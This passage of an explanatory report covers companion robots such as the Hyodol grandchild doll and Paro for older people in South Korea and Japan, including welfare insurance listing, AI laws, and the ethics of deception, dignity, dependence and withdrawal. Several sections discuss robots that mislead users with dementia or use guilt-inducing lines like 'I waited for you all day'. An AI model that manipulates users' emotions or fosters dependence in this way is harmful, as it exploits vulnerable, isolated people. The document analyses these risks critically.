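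A maker can avoid some of this by describing its robot as a companion. The health claims made for Hyodol make that description harder to defend. Above a list of studies on its website, Hyodol claims proof that the doll reduces depression and suicidal thoughts and helps people take their medicine more reliably. When the city of Gumi lent dolls to 14 people with mild dementia in 2023, Asia Business Daily's *Gumi Dementia Safety Center Provides AI Care Robot 'Hyodol' Service* presented the doll's songs and quizzes as a way to prevent dementia or stop it getting worse.

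Treating depression and slowing dementia are medical aims. South Korea bars companies from advertising an ordinary product as if it had the effects of a medical device, and its advertising law requires them to have evidence for factual claims. A list of published papers isn't necessarily an advertisement for treatment, so the website may be lawful. But most of the studies had no comparison group, so "proof" is too strong.

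If Hyodol's maker sought approval for the doll as a treatment for depression, it would need clinical evidence of both benefit and safety. A regulator might then ask about users who got worse or became dependent on the doll. Such an application is one of the few existing ways emotional design could get a serious safety review. Companies have little reason to seek that review while local governments will buy the dolls without it.

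### How a product joins the welfare equipment list

Welfare equipment listing matters more to most makers, because it determines whether long-term care insurance will pay. In South Korea, the authorities first add a type of equipment, such as a walking frame, to the list, and the health minister publishes the change in an official notice. Companies then apply to the National Health Insurance Service to have their own products accepted under that type.

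Asia Business Daily's *NHIS to Accept New Welfare Equipment Product Benefit Applications* describes a 2023 application round for new types of equipment. The benefit list then had 18 types, including commodes, bath chairs, canes, wheelchairs and electric beds. Companies had five days to apply and had to submit samples.

The insurer has since added conversational emotional-support devices on its own authority, so companion robots have passed the first stage, but each robot still has to qualify individually. Price is also a problem, because the scheme has capped welfare equipment at 1.6 million won per person a year, roughly the price of a Hyodol by some accounts. A woman who bought the doll through insurance might have nothing left that year for a walking frame or a cushion against pressure sores. Renting out the dolls could avoid this.

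Japan also decides first which types of equipment the insurance will cover. Companies and others can propose a new type, and an expert panel advises the MHLW. In 2022 the ministry added a sensor that predicts when someone will need the toilet. For each rented product of an accepted type, the ministry publishes the average price and sets a price ceiling. Municipalities run the insurance and pay the claims.

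A companion robot would have difficulty even at the first stage. Under the ministry's criteria, welfare equipment should make people more independent or reduce the work of caring for them. It shouldn't be an ordinary household product or a treatment, and it should be meant to support basic actions such as getting up and moving about, which Paro does not do. Japan's insurance also covers only 100,000 yen of equipment purchases a year, far below Paro's price. The care-technology catalogue described earlier is separate, and a listing there does not qualify a product for insurance coverage.

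Asia Business Daily's *The Era of 10 Million Elderly, Learning from Japan* counted 690 welfare equipment products in South Korea in 2024 and 16,837 in Japan. Japan has far more older people, but the difference remains large after allowing for that:

- South Korea: 690 products ÷ 9.73 million people aged 65 or over = about 71 per million
- Japan: 16,837 products ÷ 36.23 million people = about 465 per million

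The Korean industry blames strict registration and price controls. It also argues that companies have little reason to improve a listed product because it is sure to sell. Manufacturers would benefit from looser rules, and some of Japan's products may be different sizes or versions of the same product. Still, a gap of more than six to one suggests that South Korea's system is hard to enter.

In June 2026, Song Yun-a of the Korea Insurance Research Institute gave a different reason for expanding the list. She argued that insurance should cover some new technologies because care workers are scarce and more users have severe needs. 아이뉴스24's *보험연 "신기술·인센티브로 돌봄 인력 부족 대응해야"* (2026) reports that she also recommended incentives for care homes that adopt them.

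### The dispute over certification in November 2026

In its October road map, the government promised faster listing for technology that works. By mid-November, the insurer and the robot makers were arguing over certification. According to 이데일리's *유예 없이 높인 인증 문턱* (2026), the insurer had tightened the criteria for AI care robots without a grace period. Makers complained that they hadn't had enough time to respond, and the insurer answered that it does not consult on certification criteria beforehand.

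The insurer will pay most of the price of every listed robot, so it has good reason not to let the sellers negotiate the test. A tougher test may also be justified for a device that frail people rely on in an emergency. But the makers' reported complaint was about the short notice, and the insurer could have written the criteria alone and still announced them six months before they applied.

Other Korean regulators do consult. In 2024, the food and drug safety ministry published draft changes to its medical-device categories and invited comments. Wheelchair makers could point out mistakes but could not veto the changes.

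Small companies will probably suffer most from sudden changes. A start-up may have to redesign a part, pay for new tests and wait for another round of applications before it can sell anything through insurance. Users could also lose out if a local scheme ends before any robot qualifies for coverage.

Certification could also become the most effective rule on emotional design, because makers that want insurance money will have to meet the insurer's requirements. The insurer has created a category for devices that give emotional support, so it would be reasonable to test how they do it. For example, it could require robots to let users make them less affectionate, or to have a tested response when someone talks about suicide. Makers would need time to build these features, which is another reason to give them proper notice.

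### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to companies that develop AI and to companies that build another firm's AI into their products, as Hyodol's maker does with ChatGPT.

The act's disclosure duty requires companies to tell users in advance that a product is based on generative AI and to label its output as AI-generated. In a spoken conversation, one notice is presumably enough, without a disclaimer after every sentence. A stricter duty applies to artificial sounds and images that people could easily mistake for real ones. It would very likely cover a doll that copied the voice of a user's actual grandson.

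This duty applies regardless of the quality of the conversation. 구 described Hyodol in June 2026 as capable of only a low level of conversation, but its open-ended replies still come from generative AI. A doll that only plays recordings when someone touches its head may not use AI in the legal sense, so the oldest dolls could say "I missed you" with no notice required.

Disclosure is also a weak safeguard for this product. The company can put the notice in a contract or manual, which a city official may read but the user may not. The duty applies only before use, so the doll doesn't have to remind anyone later, though a woman with dementia might understand at first that her doll is a machine and be unsure a few months later. Many other users know that the doll is a machine and love it anyway, so telling them again changes very little.

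The act's other main category is high-impact AI, which covers systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields the law lists. These fields include health care, medical devices, hiring, loans, transport and official decisions about public services, but not companionship. A doll used only for conversation would therefore probably fall outside the category, even if it strongly affected its owner.

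Additional functions could bring it in:

- If the maker sold the doll as a medical device, it would be in a listed field.
- If software used the doll's conversations to detect depression and direct people to treatment, the maker might be operating AI in health care.
- If a city used the doll's reports to decide who gets home visits, the system could count as AI for decisions about public services.

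A company that is unsure whether its product is high-impact can ask the science ministry. If it is, the company must manage the product's risks, protect users, keep records and have people supervise the system. It must also be able to explain the AI's results as far as technically possible. It should try to assess the effect on basic rights, and public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give preference to products with such an assessment.

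These duties would considerably strengthen the safeguards on a doll. A sensible risk plan would cover dependence, bad advice and missed emergencies. But the company would write the plan, and the act doesn't list dependence as something the company must measure. The act also wouldn't prevent the doll from calling its owner "Grandma".

Separate safety duties apply to companies that build AI systems trained with extremely large amounts of computing power. A doll maker would not come under these duties just by using such a system.

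Enforcement is light so far. The maximum fine for failing to give notice is 30 million won, about the price of 19 dolls, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Companies had some reason to want the delay, because the act is new and its categories are broad.

### The ethics principles and the promised care guideline

In August 2026 the South Korean government adopted national AI ethics principles under Article 27 of the act. *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시* (정, 2026) reports that they replace a 2020 version and are not legally binding. The seven principles cover human-centredness, privacy, fairness, responsibility, safety, reliability and transparency. They are addressed to users and the government as well as companies.

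The principle closest to emotional design is human-centredness. AI should support people's own judgment, have a clearly defined role, and let a person step in when necessary. Everyone involved should guard against relying on it too much. Under the privacy principle, nobody should use AI for unjustified surveillance.

It isn't obvious how much reliance on a robot is too much for someone who lives alone. A woman who asks her doll whether to take a second pill is relying on it too much, though talking to it every evening may be her best option if nobody else is there. The principles could help a welfare centre ask whether someone relies on a doll too much, but a manufacturer couldn't test its doll against them.

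In its October road map, 이 reported, the health ministry promised an ethics guideline and a legal basis for using AI safely in welfare. The guideline could answer questions that general AI rules leave open, such as whether a doll may say it is lonely, or what staff should do when a user refuses to go out without it. If the legal basis mainly gives the ministry power to collect and share data, it will not protect these users emotionally.

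The health ministry will also have to fit its rules with other AI legislation. By November 2026, members of the current National Assembly had introduced 477 AI bills, at more than four times the monthly rate of the previous Assembly, according to *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* (조, 2026). On 6 November, the national AI strategy committee adopted a framework for keeping ministries' AI laws consistent with the Basic Act. Consistency would spare robot makers from having to meet conflicting definitions of AI. It could also discourage the health ministry from writing a stricter rule for companion robots, if officials treat the Basic Act as the upper limit.

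### Japan's promotion law and voluntary guidelines

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. The act mainly promotes AI research and use. It created a government AI headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national plan. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government measures, but the act has no fines and no category like high-impact AI. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then offer guidance or advice.

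Japan's act itself requires neither disclosure nor a test for a talking doll. More detailed guidance is in the voluntary *AI Guidelines for Business*, which METI and the communications ministry first issued in 2024. The guidelines deal with emotions more directly than South Korea's binding law does. Under them, companies should not develop or provide AI that aims to unfairly manipulate people's decisions, thoughts or emotions. Companies should also watch for excessive reliance on AI and act against it where necessary. The transparency principle adds that they should let people know when they are using AI.

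The important word is "unfairly". A doll that cheers up a widow influences her emotions by design, and few people would call that unfair, but almost everyone would if it said it would be heartbroken unless she renewed her subscription. "I waited for you all day" falls somewhere in between, because it sells nothing but could make her feel guilty. The guidelines give no method for deciding such a case, and no one has to decide it before the doll goes on sale.

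Japan has one binding rule on the exploitation of affection. A 2018 amendment to the Consumer Contract Act lets some buyers cancel a contract if a salesperson took advantage of their feelings. The buyer must have little experience of social life and wrongly believe that the salesperson returns their affection. The salesperson must know this and say that the relationship will end unless the buyer signs.

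Parliament wrote the rule with human sellers in mind, so a court would have to decide whether a robot's words count as those of the company behind it. An 82-year-old might also have trouble showing a lack of social experience. The rule wouldn't cover a doll that only prompts its user to pat its head. Still, it shows that a legislature can define a harmful use of affection quite precisely without banning affection from business.

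Care regulations don't cover emotional design either. The MHLW's definition of a communication device sets no limit on it. Officials could interpret "safety" in the planned robot certification scheme broadly enough to include users' dependence on a robot, but the usual robot tests wouldn't measure that.

### China's more direct approach

China's internet regulator proposed much more specific rules in December 2025, in a draft on AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. Providers would have to make clear that users were dealing with AI, watch for signs of dependence, and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user talked about suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers would also have to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and could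 not offer them a service that simulated their relatives. Whether this last ban would cover Hyodol, the Korean doll, depends on the meaning of "simulate". A copy of a user's real grandson would clearly break the rule, but a fictional seven-year-old who calls every user "Grandma" might not. If read broadly, the rule would ban the doll's central feature, even for people who understand the pretence and enjoy it.

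### The grandchild doll under each rule

The table applies the AI rules and ISO 13482 to a doll that uses a language model and speaks as a grandchild.

| Rule | Must it disclose that it is AI? | Does it limit the family role? | Must anyone test for dependence? | Must it handle a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 (voluntary) | No | No | No | No |
| Korea's AI Basic Act, ordinary generative AI | Yes, before use | No | No | No |
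| Korea's AI Basic Act, if high-impact | Yes, before use | No | Not specifically | Not specifically, but people must supervise it |
| Korea's ethics principles (voluntary) | General transparency | No | No, but warn against over-reliance | Allow human intervention where needed |
| Japan's AI guidelines (voluntary) | Yes | Only if it manipulates emotions unfairly | No, but take care over reliance | Only general safety |
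| China's December 2025 draft | Yes, with reminders | Yes, for simulated relatives of older users | Yes, monitor for it | Yes |

The lack of a crisis rule is the gap that would be easiest to justify closing. People can reasonably disagree about whether a doll should act like family, but hardly anyone thinks it should respond to a suicide threat with a song. The doll that alerted Daejeon's control centre did so because the city and its supplier had arranged for it, and none of the AI rules in force in South Korea specifically required them to. A similar doll in another city could lawfully offer a few kind words without alerting anyone.

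A crisis rule would have to cover both the doll's software and the staff who respond to its alerts. Developers could test the software with several hundred expressions of despair, including indirect ones and ones in regional dialects, and count how many it misses and how often it raises a false alarm. If the rule required alerts but not staff, a maker could comply even if no one was there to read them.

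Dependence is harder to regulate because there is no agreed way to measure it. Hours of use are a poor guide, since a bedridden person may benefit from talking to a doll all day. More useful signs would be that a user has stopped going out, distrusts human helpers or becomes very distressed when the doll is away for repair. Visiting workers could ask about these signs every few months. A law that required a "dependence test" today would probably lead to a questionnaire of doubtful value.

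Public buyers can set conditions in their contracts without waiting for a law. South Jeolla bought its 1,100 dolls through a supply contract, and an order that large gives a province room to negotiate. It could ask for a spoken reminder that the doll is a machine, a plan for responding when a user mentions suicide, and a setting that stops the doll from saying it waited all day when the user comes home. The maker would have to test the crisis plan properly, but the homecoming line is a recording and should cost very little to replace.

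## Is it acceptable to give a lonely person a robot that acts like family?

Giving a lonely person such a robot can be acceptable if the user understands that it is a machine, keeps the human contact she already has, and gets help when the robot breaks or has to be returned. Critics object that the robot deceives its user, demeans her, makes her dependent and gives other people an excuse to stay away. Loss of human contact is probably the most serious worry, and it depends more on budgets and families than on the robot. The worry about deception is hardest to answer when the user has dementia.

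### Does the comfort depend on a false belief?

The best-known case against companion robots is *In the hands of machines?* (2006), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow. They accept that some people will feel loved by robots and be happier for it, and that happiness is good in itself. But they object that this happiness usually depends on a mistake. A robot can't love anyone, so a woman who feels loved by one is usually wrong about what it is, even if she would never state that belief aloud. Most people want to be loved and to have friends, and falsely believing that they have these things doesn't give them what they want.

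The Sparrows compare this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people a convincing illusion of a better life. Most people say they would refuse to swap their real life for it. The Sparrows add that anyone who sets out to create such an illusion is manipulating the user, even if the aim is to make her happy.

A better score on a depression questionnaire doesn't refute this argument. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, distinguishes happiness from the objective parts of welfare. On this view, a future in which robots did all the caring for very old people would be a dystopia even if those people were content.

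The usual reply is that many users aren't deceived. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, suggest that older people may knowingly play along, as readers do with a novel. They cite research in which children still saw two robots as possible friends after being shown the machinery. Older people may respond differently from children, but the result suggests that people can still feel affection for a robot after learning how it works.

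Korean users' descriptions of their robots fit either view. The four people the Korea Herald interviewed called theirs "human" or "family", and none called it a machine or a doll, according to the article republished by Inquirer. They may be making the mistake the Sparrows describe, or they may be speaking like the many people who call a dog family while knowing it is a dog. An interviewer could learn more by asking users whether the doll misses them when it is switched off.

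Sparrow and Sparrow also considered users who are not deceived about the robot. They compared such a user's enjoyment to having an interesting view from the window, and doubted that it would improve her life much. They also wrote that no robot of the time could simulate emotion well enough to interest a normal adult for more than a few hours. That may have been fair in 2006, but some Hyodol users have now talked to their dolls for many months. An undeceived user may therefore get more from a robot than the Sparrows expected. It is still unclear how much of the comfort would remain if every user fully understood the doll.

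Some false beliefs are also much more dangerous than others. A woman who half believes that her doll is fond of her may come to no harm, but she could die if she believes that it understands chest pain and will fetch someone. Jin Deok-soon's Hyodol tells her that it "will help" her, which is kind but doesn't make clear what it can do. Correcting false beliefs about what the doll can do matters more than convincing her that it has no feelings.

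Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that robots can deceive people harmfully even when their designers mean well, and ask who should then be responsible. Kim Ji-hee, who heads the company that makes Hyodol, told AFP that the doll was designed to "love its users unconditionally" (carried by Arab News), and she seems sincere about wanting to comfort them. If a Korean doll deceives someone harmfully, those responsible could include the company that wrote the line and the city that chose the user.

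### Does the reply hold for people with dementia?

The argument that users are knowingly playing along is much weaker for people with dementia. Playing along requires a user to enjoy the doll as if it were a child while remembering that it is a machine, and dementia can make them forget that. Korean cities already lend talking dolls to people with dementia, so this is a practical problem.

Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023) point out in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* that human caregivers of people with dementia often need to use white lies or misdirection, and that it is reasonable to ask whether robots should too. For example, if a woman keeps asking for her husband, who died 20 years ago, a carer may say that he is out, because the truth would make her grieve all over again. If that is acceptable, letting her believe that a doll enjoys a cuddle seems fairly mild.

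However, a carer chooses a lie for one person at one bad moment and can drop it if it makes things worse, whereas the doll's pretence continues all day with every user. Some of the doll's lines could also cause the kind of distress that the carer's lie is meant to relieve. For example, a woman who thinks the doll is a real child might refuse to go to her day centre because she can't leave a seven-year-old at home alone.

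A sensible approach would be to judge the doll by its effect on her. Staff don't need to correct her whenever she tucks it in, but they shouldn't tell her it is alive, and they should switch off lines in which it says it is waiting or hungry. A robot that doesn't speak, such as the seal Paro, avoids some of these problems. She is still deceived, as the Sparrows would say, but someone with advanced dementia often can't regain an accurate view of the world, whatever her carers do.

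### Is it demeaning to give an adult a doll?

Sparrow and Sparrow say that giving older people robots when they need affection shows "a gross lack of respect". They see it as part of a wider habit of treating old people as a problem for experts to solve. *Granny and the robots* adds the risk of infantilisation, which means treating adults like small children. Critics of ordinary doll therapy say it rests on the idea of dementia as a second childhood, and that carers who think this way become more controlling.

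It's easy to see what they mean. Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old in Yongin, spent years working as a hairdresser and raising a daughter alone. After she had back surgery, a public service gave her a Hyodol, a doll with pigtails and a gingham dress. Some people dislike the doll at first, as several users in Jung and Kim's paper did.

Hyodol acts like a child, so the user becomes the adult who gives care, which may be a more dignified role than being a patient. *Granny and the robots* also cites a study in which older people felt they had "permission" to play with robots because the researchers presented it as a valued, grown-up activity.

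Sharkey (2014), in *Robots and human dignity*, separates the dignity that every human being has and can't lose from kinds that people can have more or less of. She then turns to the capability approach, which judges a situation by what it leaves a person able to do and be. By that standard, the same doll could be good for one woman's dignity if it gets her up in the morning and off to the senior centre, but bad for another's if she stays in to keep it company and so can do less.

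Human care isn't always dignified either. *Granny and the robots* retells a case from a British parliamentary report, in which a man in hospital spent an hour and a half asking for a urine bottle. When his wife complained, the nurse told her not to worry, because they would have changed the sheets. Some people might well prefer a machine for such help.

How an official offers the doll probably matters as much as the doll itself. An official who lets a person try several robots, choose an adult voice or say no without embarrassment is treating them as an adult. This is harder when the person already depends on the welfare centre for other help.

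### What happens when users depend on the robot, or lose it?

In June 2026, the newspaper Segye Ilbo ran 구's investigation under a headline about older people who depend on conversational AI. The headline also quoted a call for "real care robots" that go beyond chatbots. Interviews with other news outlets show what dependence can look like. Kim Choong-ki told the Korea Herald that he "felt so empty" and just waited while his Hyodol was away for a month for repair. Yoon Jae-duk finds that conversations at the senior centre rarely last long, so he wants to get home quickly and talk to his screen-based robot, Dasom. Bang, who prefers her doll to people, told AFP, "When I'm with Hyodol, I never get hurt."

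The strongest version of this objection is that a companion that never argues, gets tired or has other plans could make human company seem like hard work. Bang's remark comes close to this. Sparrow and Sparrow argued that friends and pets are rewarding partly because they have their own needs, which can be inconvenient. Hyodol's scripted requests imitate these needs but never really inconvenience anyone.

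Still, these stories don't show that the robots caused the withdrawal. Bang had been badly hurt by people, and Yoon might have left the senior centre early even before he had a robot to talk to at home. Journalists also tend to pick users with strong feelings. In their study of Hyodol users, Yoon and colleagues found both greater autonomy and excessive dependence, which suggests that the effect varies a lot.

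Yoon has had schizophrenia and used to hear voices, and he says he has needed much less medication since he got Dasom. That could be a real improvement, but his doctor should judge that. Before a welfare centre gives a talking robot to someone with this history, it should tell the person's doctor, if the person agrees.

People of all ages turn to AI for comfort. In a South Korean health ministry survey, 68.8% of people who had used AI in the past month had used it for emotional purposes, according to 서울신문's *퇴사도 이별도 ‘AI 처방전’…6명 중 1명 그 조언 따랐다* (2026). The survey also found that 17.8% had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on AI advice. Young people were more dependent on AI, and guidelines followed. It seems inconsistent to worry about teenagers' attachment to chatbots while paying for dolls designed to win older people's affection.

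Petrova (2026) reports in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* that AI companions can improve younger users' mental health while damaging their offline relationships, which gives some grounds for concern. Both effects were stronger when people used augmented reality, which places a digital character in the user's real surroundings, than when they only exchanged text. The research wasn't about robots, but a robot doll in the home is also more vivid than text, so researchers should test whether it strengthens these effects too.

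#### Taking the robot away

One Japanese study looked directly at loss. Yamazaki, Nishio and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults*, lent a small talking humanoid called RoBoHoN to older people near Osaka for between one and four months, then took it away. The 13 people in the results were 83 years old on average. All but one, who had a room in a nursing home, lived alone in their own homes. They rated three statements from 1 to 5:

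| Statement | When the robot left | Two months later |
|---|---|---|
| I feel close to RoBoHoN | 4.69 | 4.62 |
| I feel lonely | 1.77 | 2.77 |
| I am satisfied with my relationship with RoBoHoN | 3.69 | 3.54 |

Only the rise in loneliness was statistically significant. Two months after the robot had gone, people felt almost as close to it as before. An 86-year-old woman said she had felt lonely for over a month and still thought of the robot about seven times a day. Her neighbour lent her a talking thermometer shaped like an animal, hoping it would help. The woman in the nursing home had been screaming and yelling every day before the robot came, and her caregiver said she did so more often after it left, especially at night.

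Others coped well. One woman got used to the robot's absence in about a week, and some said that housework, day services or visits from helpers distracted them. Despite the distress, participants generally remembered the relationship as worthwhile.

The researchers hadn't measured loneliness in this way before the robot arrived, so the increase may simply have returned people to their usual level. There was also no comparison group. On the other hand, the researchers left out three of the 18 original participants, who bought a robot of their own when the loan ended, so the study may have lost some of its most attached users.

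A defender of companion robots could argue that grief comes with any attachment, and that nobody thinks it wrong to give a lonely man a dog because the dog will die. That is a good argument against banning the robots, but it doesn't excuse a scheme that takes a doll away because the financial year has ended, or leaves a man waiting a month for a repair, when better planning could have prevented either.

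### Will other people visit less?

Sparrow and Sparrow expected care providers to use robots to replace staff, whatever the designers intended. Staff made up 75–80% of operating costs in Australian homes for people with high needs, so a manager short of money would try to cut staff costs first. They argued that even a cleaning robot could do harm, because the cleaner it replaces may be the only person an isolated man talks to regularly.

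Families could also become less involved. *Granny and the robots* imagines a relative saying, "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to". Oh Sun-hwa, the nurse who recommended Bang's doll, told AFP that dolls had significantly eased depression among older people living alone, but she feared that families might visit less. Bang told TaiwanPlus that the doll was better than her daughter, because it was right next to her and her daughter lived far away. Her daughter also has health problems, so Bang's remark doesn't show that the doll has replaced any visits.

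Supporters answer that robots can add to human care. The economist Karen Eggleston, whose research found that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more people, made this case in Seoul in September 2025. According to SNU AIHC's *Long-term care and the potential benefits of AI-enabled robotics* (2025), a summary of the talk, robots should strengthen what carers can do instead of replacing them. But her evidence comes mostly from monitoring devices in care homes, so we can learn little from it about a doll in a private home.

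A robot can also give people something to talk about. *Granny and the robots* describes an 84-year-old man who talked much more to his children after he got Aibo, Sony's robotic dog, and care-home residents who talked more to each other around Paro. Psychiatric News' *Robotic pets may improve positive affect in community dwelling older adults* reports that owners of robot pets showed them off and invited others to play with them, but that study was small and relied on what caregivers said. The four-week Tokyo trial found no clear change in contact with friends and relatives, but it was too short to detect a son gradually phoning less or a council cutting its visiting budget the following year.

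Korea's health minister, Jeong Eun-kyeong, has promised that AI will not replace people. Her promise is compatible with Nam's warning against cutting face-to-face services, but it is weaker than it sounds. With care workers so scarce, human contact could fall without anyone losing a job, because the state could use robots instead of hiring more workers. A better promise would be that each user will get at least as many hours with a person as she did before the robot came.

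That would also satisfy Korean writers on care ethics. 김 reviewed 16 papers in *소셜 돌봄 로봇(SCR)의 돌봄 윤리* and concluded that social robots should be used to support existing relationships, not to cut costs or replace labour. Both governments fund care robots largely to save labour, so they may find this hard to accept.

#### Would older people choose the robot?

Sparrow and Sparrow proposed that older people themselves should decide, through a deliberative poll. A representative group would question robot makers, care experts and critics, and then vote. The organisers would have to ask people to choose between a robot and realistic alternatives, such as a shorter period of human care, not just between a robot and nothing.

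South Jeolla's scheme shows what one such alternative might look like. It cost 3 billion won over three years for 1,100 people. If an hour of a care worker's time costs 15,000 won, the same money would have bought:

- 1 billion won a year ÷ 15,000 won = about 66,700 hours a year
- 66,700 hours ÷ 1,100 people = about 61 hours each, or 70 minutes a week

Travel and supervision would shorten the weekly visit, perhaps to 50 minutes. The province would need around 37 full-time workers, which seems possible even with a labour shortage. So the choice is roughly between that weekly visit and a doll that is there day and night.

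Many people would probably choose a weekly visitor over the doll. Others might prefer the doll, especially if they find visitors tiring or feel like a burden. The Sparrows thought it highly unlikely that older people would endorse robots in most care roles. That prediction seems less reliable now that some users refuse to give their robots back, but those users weren't choosing between the doll and a weekly visitor.

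### Are people in Japan and South Korea readier to accept robots?

People often say that the Japanese are unusually comfortable with robots because, in Shinto, objects can have spirits as living things do, and because generations grew up with friendly robots in comics. If that were true, the objections above might look like Western worries.

Opinion polls offer only limited support for the claim, because they asked different questions. In a 2012 European Union survey, 60% of respondents wanted to ban robots from the care of children, older people and disabled people. In a 2013 Japanese government poll, about two thirds said they would want care robots used if they needed care themselves. The European question included children, while the Japanese one was about help with care in general, and people who would welcome a robot that lifts them out of bed may not want one that says it loves them.

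Researchers who asked people in different countries the same questions found less of a contrast. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people in seven countries about robots. Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half the sample came from online communities of Aibo fans, so it didn't represent any country well. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2009), in *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?*, compared staff at an American and a Japanese university. The Japanese staff had more experience with robots, but both groups had more pleasant associations with people than with robots. Both studies are old, and neither was about companion robots for older people.

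The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson gives a more political explanation in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018), arguing that Japan's government and companies have promoted robots in ways that support conventional ideas of the family and the nation. A household robot is supposed to help with care without changing family roles or bringing in foreign workers. James Wright, who watched care staff struggle with robots near Tokyo, also doubts that the people who have to use robots share Japan's enthusiasm for them. Few Japanese care homes have adopted communication devices, even with a subsidy available, which supports his view.

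Korean culture could make a robot grandchild either more or less welcome. Respect for parents and grandparents gives Hyodol's character much of its appeal, but the same value can make it shameful to have a machine do what a child should. Korean scholars raise much the same objections as the Sparrows. *AI/로봇 기반 노인 돌봄의 윤리적 딜레마* (2025), a literature review, lists the conflict between human relationships and dependence on technology as one of its four main dilemmas.

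Culture still matters for design. *A sociocultural perspective on AI assistive technology for older adults' social connectedness* (You and Choi, 2025), a research review, recommends making such technology culturally relevant to its users. A doll that speaks a woman's dialect may comfort her more than one with a Seoul accent. But a social worker can't infer from most Koreans' views of robots whether a particular woman wants one.

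### Which limits could both sides accept?

Better design won't satisfy someone who thinks a robot grandchild is wrong in principle. But critics and makers could probably agree on quite a few limits, because most of the limits wouldn't make the doll less comforting or useful.

The easiest safeguard is for the doll to answer plainly and honestly when a user sincerely asks whether it is alive or can get help. It could stay in character and say, "I'm a robot, Grandma. I can't feel pain, but I can call the centre for you." Testers could ask these questions in many ways, including in dialect, and check every answer. For someone with dementia, a short, gentle answer is enough, and the doll shouldn't keep bringing the subject up.

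The two sides would still disagree about whether the doll should say "I love you". The Sparrows would presumably want it never to, while for Kim Ji-hee unconditional love is the point of the character. One compromise would be to turn on such lines only if the user asks for them after hearing them in a demonstration.

The doll could also encourage human contact. When its owner comes home, it could ask whom she saw and whether she had a good time. This would still welcome her warmly without making her feel guilty for going out. *Granny and the robots* suggests that a robot could also track its user's contact with people and alert carers if she is being neglected. To do that well, a doll would have to monitor visitors, who haven't agreed to it. A simpler version would ask her once a week whether she would like to ring someone. For people like Jin, who says she has no friends, the scheme would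 need to provide a volunteer to answer, or the question would only remind them that they have nobody to call.

*Granny and the robots* also proposes guidelines on how long anyone may be left alone with a robot. Such a limit could work in a care home, where staff are nearby, but it makes little sense for a woman who lives alone, since taking the doll away for the afternoon wouldn't bring her a visitor. A rule that the scheme can't reduce her visits would be more useful to her.

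Finally, every scheme should plan for repairs and the end of the loan before it hands out any robots. Users need to know from the start when the loan ends and whether they can keep the doll. During a repair, they should get a spare that already has their settings. South Jeolla would have needed 55 spares to have one for every 20 users. At 1.6 million won each, they would have cost 88 million won, about 3% of the scheme's budget.

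When a robot has to be removed permanently, a support worker could visit more often for the first few weeks. The woman near Osaka who missed hers for over a month said the first three days to a week were especially tough. If the robot is a soft doll, the scheme could remove the electronics and let the user keep the body. A silent doll might comfort some people and upset others, so the worker should ask first.
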